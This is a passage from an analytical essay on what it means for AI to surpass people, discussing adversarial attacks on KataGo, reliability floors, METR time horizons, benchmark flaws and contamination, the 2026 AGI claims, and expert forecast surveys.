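The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations. But another attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's training compute, won 42% against the same defender even when it ran 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to protect a program from any one known attack, but the program could then be beaten with a slightly different ring, which a person would handle just as easily. These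 results date from 2024, so they do not establish whether the current KataGo has the same weakness.

### Whether KataGo had surpassed people

If winning is enough, KataGo had surpassed professionals at Go against opponents who play normally, but not against an opponent who knows the ring attack. A supporter of KataGo could call the test with the ring attack unfair, because every imperfect player has weaknesses and nobody has trained a program for thousands of processor-days against a frozen copy of a human champion. If surpassing people required having no weaknesses, only a program that plays perfectly would qualify.

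Tseng and colleagues use a more reasonable standard. They call a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo fails this test, because a simple explanation is enough to teach novices to defend against the ring attack. The human champion would also adapt, and would presumably become suspicious after losing the first ring.

This also counts against KataGo under the efficiency criterion. It needed a great many practice games to learn a defence that people pick up quickly, and what it learned did not carry over to rings of other shapes.

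For the rules-only criterion, the result suggests a drawback to learning without human help. Since changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against itself may never meet a strategy that it would not try. AlphaZero's method showed that skill at Go does not require human examples, but a program with that skill can still lack something most amateurs understand. Supporters of the breadth criterion could add that if success at ordinary Go does not extend to unusual positions in the same game, it is poor evidence about other tasks.

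### Ceiling and floor

A machine can fail on ordinary requests, not only when an attacker searches for failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

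The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues gave every question to 18 models six times, without tools. From the answers, they calculated a ceiling and a floor for four tries at each question in a family. The ceiling, or what a model can do at its best, is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. The floor, or what it can do every time, is the chance that all 16 are right.

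| Model | Right on one try | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

The first five models in the table did best, and their floors average 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try but by 29 points when every answer has to be right.

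Small error rates compound over a series of steps. If a model is right with probability *p* on each step, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* in a row right with probability *p*^*n*. A model that is right 97% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). To do so 99% of the time, it would need to be right on 99.9% of the steps.

However, repeated tries at the same question are far from independent. If they were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would get four in a row right 91.5% of the time, but it did so 97.5% of the time. It nearly always fails on the same 2% or so of the questions and nearly always succeeds on the rest. This consistency doesn't help with a job made up of different steps. Astra would get ten questions drawn at random from the test all right only about 80% of the time.

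The failures are also hard to predict. When one of the 12 best models failed within a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four questions, although all four need the same skill. Different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, so asking a second model would have given little protection.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. More reasoning did little to prevent these errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its floor rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

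### How dependable people are

The test does not show that people are more dependable than the models. Four people tried each original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and answered correctly 90.8% of the time. The five best models beat the average rater on a single try. The 90.8% figure somewhat overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped questions that fewer than three of the four raters solved. People scored 80.3% across all the candidate questions.

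The raters never saw the variants or answered the same question twice, so there is no floor score for people. If their mistakes were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get all 16 answers right about 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, since people's mistakes may cluster too.

Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of models, most now superseded, got it wrong at least once. The failure rates are therefore probably higher than on the easy questions people ask every day.

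People make strange mistakes too. When one candidate question asked about an event that never happened, three of four people answered with the name of a real treaty. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. These differences fit Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as a strange intelligence.

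Whether a model meets the breadth criterion depends on how strict the standard is. The best models beat individual raters on average across a wide range of elementary skills, but none was right every time in every family of skills. A model's best answers matter more than its worst when a checker can easily reject wrong ones, as with mathematical proofs. A program that counts the pills in a photograph has no such checker unless a person counts them again.

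### METR's time horizon

Models that answer short questions reliably may still fail at long jobs. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

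METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at this figure.

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.
2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took on their successful attempts. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate.
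3. Each model attempts each task six times, and a program usually scores the results.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

One can write the curve as

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. For an 80% chance of success, *t* has to fall to *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*).

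tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, gives METR's results for GPT-5 at both levels. They were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies that *b* is about 0.8. The last two rows of the table extend the same curve.

| Required success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
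| 99% | About half a minute |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success declines only gradually as tasks get longer. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, so models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them, despite its 50% average.

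The half-minute figure is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. In that range, a tiny change in the required success rate could move the horizon from half an hour to a few minutes.

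### Current horizons and what they leave out

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The best public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

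METR needed harder tasks because the old ones no longer separated the best models. It warns that measurements above 16 hours on the old set are unreliable. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If the ratio between them is still the same as it was for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about five hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would reach 27 hours about nine months after the 50% horizon did.

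Neither figure measures how dependable people are at the same tasks. METR calculates a task's length from people's successful attempts and leaves out their failures. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of tasks that long, and skilled people may fail at many of them too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for human failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the times of successful attempts suggest. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

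Real work also tends to be messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and need little background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google found in their own research work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the METR figures from another index of AI ability, but only a very large conversion error could account for the whole gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work met Epoch's standard for employees.

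A long 50% horizon is valuable to someone who cares only about results if failures are easy to detect, but work that nobody will check requires a much higher success rate. The horizon is weak evidence that a model meets the breadth criterion, because most of the tasks involve software and METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has little bearing on the rules-only and efficiency criteria, because it does not measure how much human help or practice a model needed to acquire its skills.

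## What a benchmark score above the human baseline shows

Claims that AI has surpassed people often come with a chart in which an AI line climbs past a human line. *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance*, a typical example from Our World in Data, covers 12 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from 1998 to 2023. The human score on every benchmark is set at zero, and each AI line starts at −100. The lines are labeled with capabilities, such as "Reading comprehension" and "Nuanced language interpretation", instead of the names of the tests. But a line above zero means only that a program scored higher than a particular sample of people on a particular test.

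### One scale for twelve tests

The data come from Contextual AI, a software company, which puts the tests on a common scale with the formula

(*X* − *H*)/|*S* − *H*|,

where *X* is a program's score, *H* is the human baseline and *S* is the best AI score in the paper that introduced the test. Our World in Data multiplies the result by 100. If the first program scored 40% and people score 90%, a program with 65% appears at −50, halfway to the human line.

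The scale makes it easy to see how quickly AI caught up on each test, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI still makes, as four hypothetical tests illustrate.

| Test | First AI score | Human score | Latest AI score | Position on the chart | AI's remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 70% | +25 | 30% |
| B | 40% | 90% | 92% | +4 | 8% |
| C | 50% | 98% | 97% | −2 | 3% |
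| D | 88% | 90% | 92% | +100 | 8% |

The AI seems to do much better on test A than on test C, although it gets ten times as many questions wrong on test A. On test C, it makes one and a half times as many mistakes as people do, but it appears just below the human line. Tests B and D have the same human score and the same latest AI score. The AI is 25 times as far above the line on test D only because programs were already close to human level when test D came out.

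The chart also doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. A perfect score would appear at +100 on test A, +20 on test B and +4 on test C. Anyone who wants to know whether a program is good enough to use needs the original scores.

### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed challenge to the word "superhuman" ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). It examined the claim that programs had surpassed people on three of the benchmarks in the chart, SuperGLUE and the two versions of SQuAD. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages from Wikipedia. The best programs had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and people ranked only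 eighth on the overall leaderboard. On the two versions of SQuAD, the best programs beat the human baseline by 8.3 and 4.1 percentage points.

The human scores came from several different procedures.

| Task | Questions people answered | Hourly pay | How their answers became a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings (WiC) | 300 of 1,400 | Not given | Average of individual scores |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | Majority of five people |
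| Six other SuperGLUE tasks | 100 for each task | $23.75 | Majority of five people |
| SQuAD, first version | All | $9 | One person's answer, checked against other people's |
| SQuAD, second version | All | $10.50 | Majority of about five people |

On most SuperGLUE tasks, the programs answered the whole test, while people answered only a small part of it. A sample of 100 questions is too small to show who is more accurate when the scores are close. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89%, so the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 83% to 95%. The best program's score of 92.4% is well within that range.

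Low pay may also have lowered the human scores. The workers who set the baseline for one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. On another, people got 18% of true-or-false judgments wrong, and Declerck and colleagues could not find out how much those people were paid.

Some answers in the benchmark's answer key were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key says that it is bad to wash your hair with it. In another question, the key marks "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. A careful person loses points on such questions, while a program trained on similar data may learn the habits of the people who wrote the answers. Earlier researchers had found that programs could often judge whether one sentence followed from another without seeing the first sentence, partly because words such as "not" hinted at the answer.

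Some of the faults favoured people. On several tasks, the human baseline came from five people voting, and such a group usually does better than one person alone. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but added that "we cannot even claim the opposite". This seems right, because a faulty comparison is poor evidence either way.

The programs that beat people were specialized, each trained on examples of the task it was tested on. ChatGPT, the best-known general system at the time, scored 58% on a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect, compared with 100% for people.

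SuperGLUE and SQuAD are now of little use for judging what the best models can do. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it published results for 40 tests, and neither of these was among them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) explains that a benchmark is little help in choosing between leading systems when they all get nearly the same score. Few people would now doubt that a leading model can match a hurried online worker at answering questions about a Wikipedia passage. The evidence for that comes from later, harder tests, because the original comparison was never good enough to show it.

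### Passing the bar and practising law

If a test lacks construct validity and measures something other than the activity it is named after, even a fair comparison shows little about that activity. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, stresses the related requirements that a score predict how well the test-taker does later and mean the same thing for a new kind of test-taker or in a new setting. An intelligence test that works well for people would be useless for a dog, which would score zero partly because it cannot read.

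A test that works for people can mislead when a machine takes it. One example is the bar exam, which most people have to pass before they can practise law. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law has usually spent years at law school, and can probably also interview a client, notice that the client has left something out and remember the case next week. The exam can leave these skills largely untested because people who have the legal knowledge tend to have them too. A language model may have the knowledge without these skills. If it outscores the average candidate, it has surpassed that candidate at the exam, but the score doesn't show whether it would make a better lawyer.

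A defender of the score can say that lawyers do need the knowledge in the exam, so a model that passes is more likely to be useful in legal work than one that fails. But the score can also understate a model's abilities. Burden's dog has some intelligence despite scoring zero, and a model might likewise fail an exam because of the exam's format and still be useful in a law office.

The defender can also point to tests that are closer to the job. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

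GDPval provides much better evidence about professional work than an exam does, although its graders often disagreed and each task was clearly defined in advance. But a defender who relies on it accepts the objection to the bar exam, that one has to test the work itself.

### Practice on the same puzzles

A benchmark is contaminated if a model has trained on its questions or very similar ones. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When Qin and colleagues gave no credit for the leaked examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

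How much a leak matters depends on how far the score is above the human baseline. Suppose a model has memorized a fraction *c* of the answers and gets the remaining questions right with probability *a*. Its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *a*.

If people score 91% and the model scores 92%, a leak of one question in five could account for the model's lead. If it answered all the leaked questions correctly, it scored only 90% on the rest. If the model scores 98%, more than three quarters of the questions would have to have leaked before its accuracy on the rest fell to the human level.

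Keeping the questions secret does not fully solve the problem. ARC Prize used private puzzles for official scores on its ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests, but believes developers' models trained on similar ones anyway. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the private ones may contain little that is new to the model.

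ARC Prize's main evidence is that a Gemini 3 model used the test's colour names for numbers, although its prompt had not mentioned them. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much this helped it. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect or determine whether any developer intended it.

The seven systems in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) all did worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, with accuracy falling by 23% to 77% of its earlier level. But the second test was also harder for people, whose average accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. That is a drop of 21%, almost as large as the smallest drop among the systems. A lower estimate puts people's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 at 64%, which would make their drop only 6% and the systems look worse by comparison. Either way, a drop of 77% suggests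 that much of that system's skill depended on the first set of puzzles, though it may simply have been bad at the longer reasoning the second set requires.

By September 2026, Astra had scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.0% on the second, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Both scores are far above the average person's.

Defenders of such scores can argue that practice is not cheating. Students work through old exam papers, and nobody says that they therefore cannot do the problems. If winning at the task is enough, a model that has practised on a million puzzles and can solve the next one has the skill. Practice undermines the score only as evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems, which is what ARC Prize designed its tests to measure.

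A stronger defence is to repeat the test with new material, as OpenAI did for ExploitBench. In this benchmark, models try to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second version from ones at most three months old.

| Model | Original ExploitBench | New vulnerabilities only |
|---|---|---|
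| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra still outscored the older model on the new vulnerabilities, but its score was no longer perfect. The new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit, so training on the old ones may not explain the whole drop. Still, a reader who saw only the first column would have badly overestimated how well either model handles new cases.

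Some tests, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, use new questions each time. Margondai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It worked within the human time limit on previously unpublished problems, and the competition certified the result. Margondai and colleagues give the most weight to results like this, in which the questions are new or someone other than the developer has checked the test or the grading.

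### When the answer key is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after three engineers checked each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

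OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test accepted only solutions with a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

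About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the tests for these problems reject every reasonable solution, a programmer who made no mistakes would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much of their apparent remaining weakness may have come from faulty tests.

The faults also make it hard to say what a human would score. The programmers who originally fixed these bugs would score close to 100%, because project developers wrote the tests to fit those fixes. Another programmer, working only from the description, would fail many of the tests that the models fail.

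A model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage on these problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. The same faulty test can therefore understate the skill of a model that works from the description and overstate the skill of one that has memorized the answer.

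A defender can reply that errors in an answer key usually lower a good test-taker's score, as long as the machine has not learned them and the people faced the same ones. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, have faulty answers. Someone who always gave the right answer would score about 93.5%, so a model that scored much higher would probably have learned some of the key's wrong answers.

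Some benchmarks also prove mostly sound when audited. Experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognized. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the test, and an independent audit found that the large majority of the questions in that subset were valid. The experts' scores are for the whole test, so the comparison is imperfect, but errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

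Replacing a bad test is harder than finding its faults. In February, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The best models had scored 80.3% on these tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some of the tests accepted incomplete work. In other cases, the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution. *SWE-bench Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, still publishes results for the older benchmark but now carries the label "Flawed".

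### The "AGI era" of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" (Washington Examiner, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'AGI has arrived'*). His post mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips on which OpenAI had trained the model (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Both executives had a commercial interest in the claim, which is a good reason to check it against the evidence.

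The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), released a week after the launch, points out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, including Nilsson's employment test and robotic tests such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. One of the more recent tests is a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in his response to Huang.

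The comparison found relevant evidence for several proposed abilities, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the Turing test, the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. It warned against giving Astra credit for what other systems had done. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But the company said a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had only helped formalize and verify it.

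OpenAI's launch results have a more basic limitation as evidence that Astra surpasses people, because the tables for the 40 tests compare it only with other AI models. The announcement mentions a human baseline only for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules players have to discover. Readers can't tell from the table whether a score of 72.6% at operating a computer is better or worse than an office worker's.

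The results also do not identify Astra as the one model that reached AGI. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, while three Claude models scored between 62.1 and 65.7. If high scores across a broad range of benchmarks are enough for AGI, at least one of those models has as good a claim. Astra was far ahead on ARC-AGI-3, but a claim based on that result depends on one kind of task. Information Age quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who says that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there probably can't be a single test for AGI, given the word "general" in its name.

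Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' further objection that Astra's records depend on heavily optimized prompts. This objection seems weak for ARC-AGI-3, since OpenAI changed only two general settings. It is stronger for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, where OpenAI added instructions on writing code that a project would accept. OpenAI says it did not tune those instructions to the test, and even with them Astra only roughly tied with a Claude model on the main set of tasks.

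The table lists what Astra's results show under each criterion. Most of the results come from the launch, but the dependability result comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a November test of questions that people find easy.

| Criterion | What Astra's results show | What the tests did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at the task | 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, and help in proving a result about prime numbers that improved on the best human one | How people would score on nearly all of the launch tests |
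| Learning from the rules alone | Fails the strict reading, because it trained on human writing; on the looser reading, it finished unfamiliar games without even being told the rules | Matches against people who receive the same new rulebook |
| Learning as efficiently as a person | Fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Fast games, physical skills and learning over weeks or months |
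| Surpassing people at most tasks | High scores in mathematics, science and computer security, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work | Physical work, and comparisons with workers in most occupations |
| Better and cheaper than people | Better than most people on ARC-AGI-3, at roughly ten times the cost | Cost per successful result in ordinary jobs |
| Dependable performance | Right on every try at every variant of an easy question in 83.4% of cases | How consistent people are on the same questions |

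The result about primes is the clearest case of Astra's work going beyond what people had done. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. Astra helped to reduce it to 186. No answer key could have contained that number, so contamination and faulty keys are not a concern. But OpenAI says only that Astra "helped", so it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to people.

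Researchers judging the same model reached different verdicts because they used different criteria. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years before Astra, with the first large language models, because they could do many things nobody had trained them to do. He considers those early models general but not very good.

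Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, applies something closer to the efficiency criterion. He expects a truly intelligent machine to learn better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas current models have read far more. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had been using Astra and said it did only things he could do himself, but faster. He takes this as a reason to doubt that the model has a creative spark, though an employer who pays by the hour might be satisfied with the speed.

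## How the criterion changes forecasts

People who disagree about what it means to surpass humans are likely to disagree about when machines will do it. The clearest evidence comes from three surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though HLMI, which covers every task, would seem to imply FAOL, which covers every occupation.

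### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in six leading AI venues the year before. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. Because the survey software chose at random which questions each person saw, the gap between the two forecasts is unlikely to come from a difference between the 1,714 people who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the 774 who answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL).

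Grace and colleagues also varied how people expressed their forecasts. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both methods should describe the same belief, but people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The researchers did not know which method was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047.

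| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The early dates in the table may reflect a confident minority. In 2016, FAOL had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years on the average curve, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* shows that the median answer for a 10% chance was 50 years. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may therefore not reflect what a typical researcher believed.

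Grace and colleagues say that they do not know why FAOL comes so much later. They conclude that the gap is an effect of wording to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. But only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, people who saw the FAOL question had first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace and colleagues add that people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility.

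The forecasts for automating AI research are evidence against physical work as the main explanation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. Those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 124 years. AI research involves little manual work, and HLMI would be able to do every task in it.

The assumption about disruption also seems too weak to explain the gap. Linear interpolation between the 2023 forecasts puts the chance of HLMI by 2037 at about 30%, compared with 10% for FAOL. For disruption to explain that difference, respondents would have to expect wars or disasters to cut the chance by two thirds within 14 years.

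It seems more likely that people picture a whole job differently from a list of tasks, or that they think about when employers would really replace their staff. The second mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly told people to ignore. (Language models drafted most of that report, so the mistake may have been a machine's.)

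A third method gave a date close to the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If it had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the whole distance would take 20 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is only a rough check, because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything.

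In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still called the 2023 survey the most recent large one, so its forecasts are three years old. Such forecasts can change quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 narrow tasks moved only one year earlier on average.

### How a condition on learning moves a date

Some of the narrow tasks in the surveys limit how the machine may learn. Go is the clearest example, because AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the first survey began in May 2016. That survey asked when a machine would beat the best players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". It noted that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. With this limit on training, researchers' median forecast was 17.6 years,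 or about 2034, for something machines had already done without it.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Condition on learning | Median forecast | Has a machine done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | No more training games than those players have played | 17.6 years (about 2034) | Apparently not |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | "no game-specific knowledge" | 8.8 years (about 2025) | Yes, on the usual 57 games, if it may practise each one |
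| Play a random computer game, even a difficult one, as well as a novice | "less than 10 minutes of game time" | 12.4 years (about 2028) | Yes for small turn-based games, but not clearly for others |

The Atari condition could rule out only knowledge that programmers supply, or it could also rule out practice. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites the paper on Agent57, a DeepMind program that in 2020 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. Its developers gave it no knowledge of any particular game, but it practised each one for far longer than a person could. Agent57 therefore met the condition on the first reading about five years before the median date, at least for those 57 games, but did not meet it on the second.

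A related question in the survey supports the looser reading. Respondents estimated when a machine would outperform novices on half of the Atari games with no game-specific knowledge and after only 20 minutes of practice. The time limit would make no sense if having no game-specific knowledge already ruled out practice.

Grace and colleagues asked about Atari again in 2022 and 2023. They kept all the old tasks, whether or not they thought a machine had already done them, and their method could produce only future dates. An aggregate forecast for a task is therefore not evidence that machines cannot do it yet.

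The random-game item allows the machine to train on other games, so a language model's earlier training does not disqualify it. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3's private games is the best evidence that a machine has met this condition. But ARC Prize designed those games for its test instead of drawing them at random from all computer games. Ten minutes of "game time" is also poorly defined in a game that waits for the player to move. If unfamiliar turn-based games are enough, a machine met the condition about two years early, but if the random choice could be a fast action game, nobody has shown that a machine can meet it.

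The Go condition also has a loophole. A program could finish only 50,000 games but simulate millions of possible continuations while playing them, and it is unclear from the question whether those count.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong when the criterion is fairly clear. The 2023 survey asked when AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved mathematical problems, would solve one without further human input. According to the 2024 preprint, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2050. OpenAI's October 2026 results, most of which came from a single prompt to a single agent, seem to meet the condition 24 years before that date.

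### Most tasks or nearly all of them

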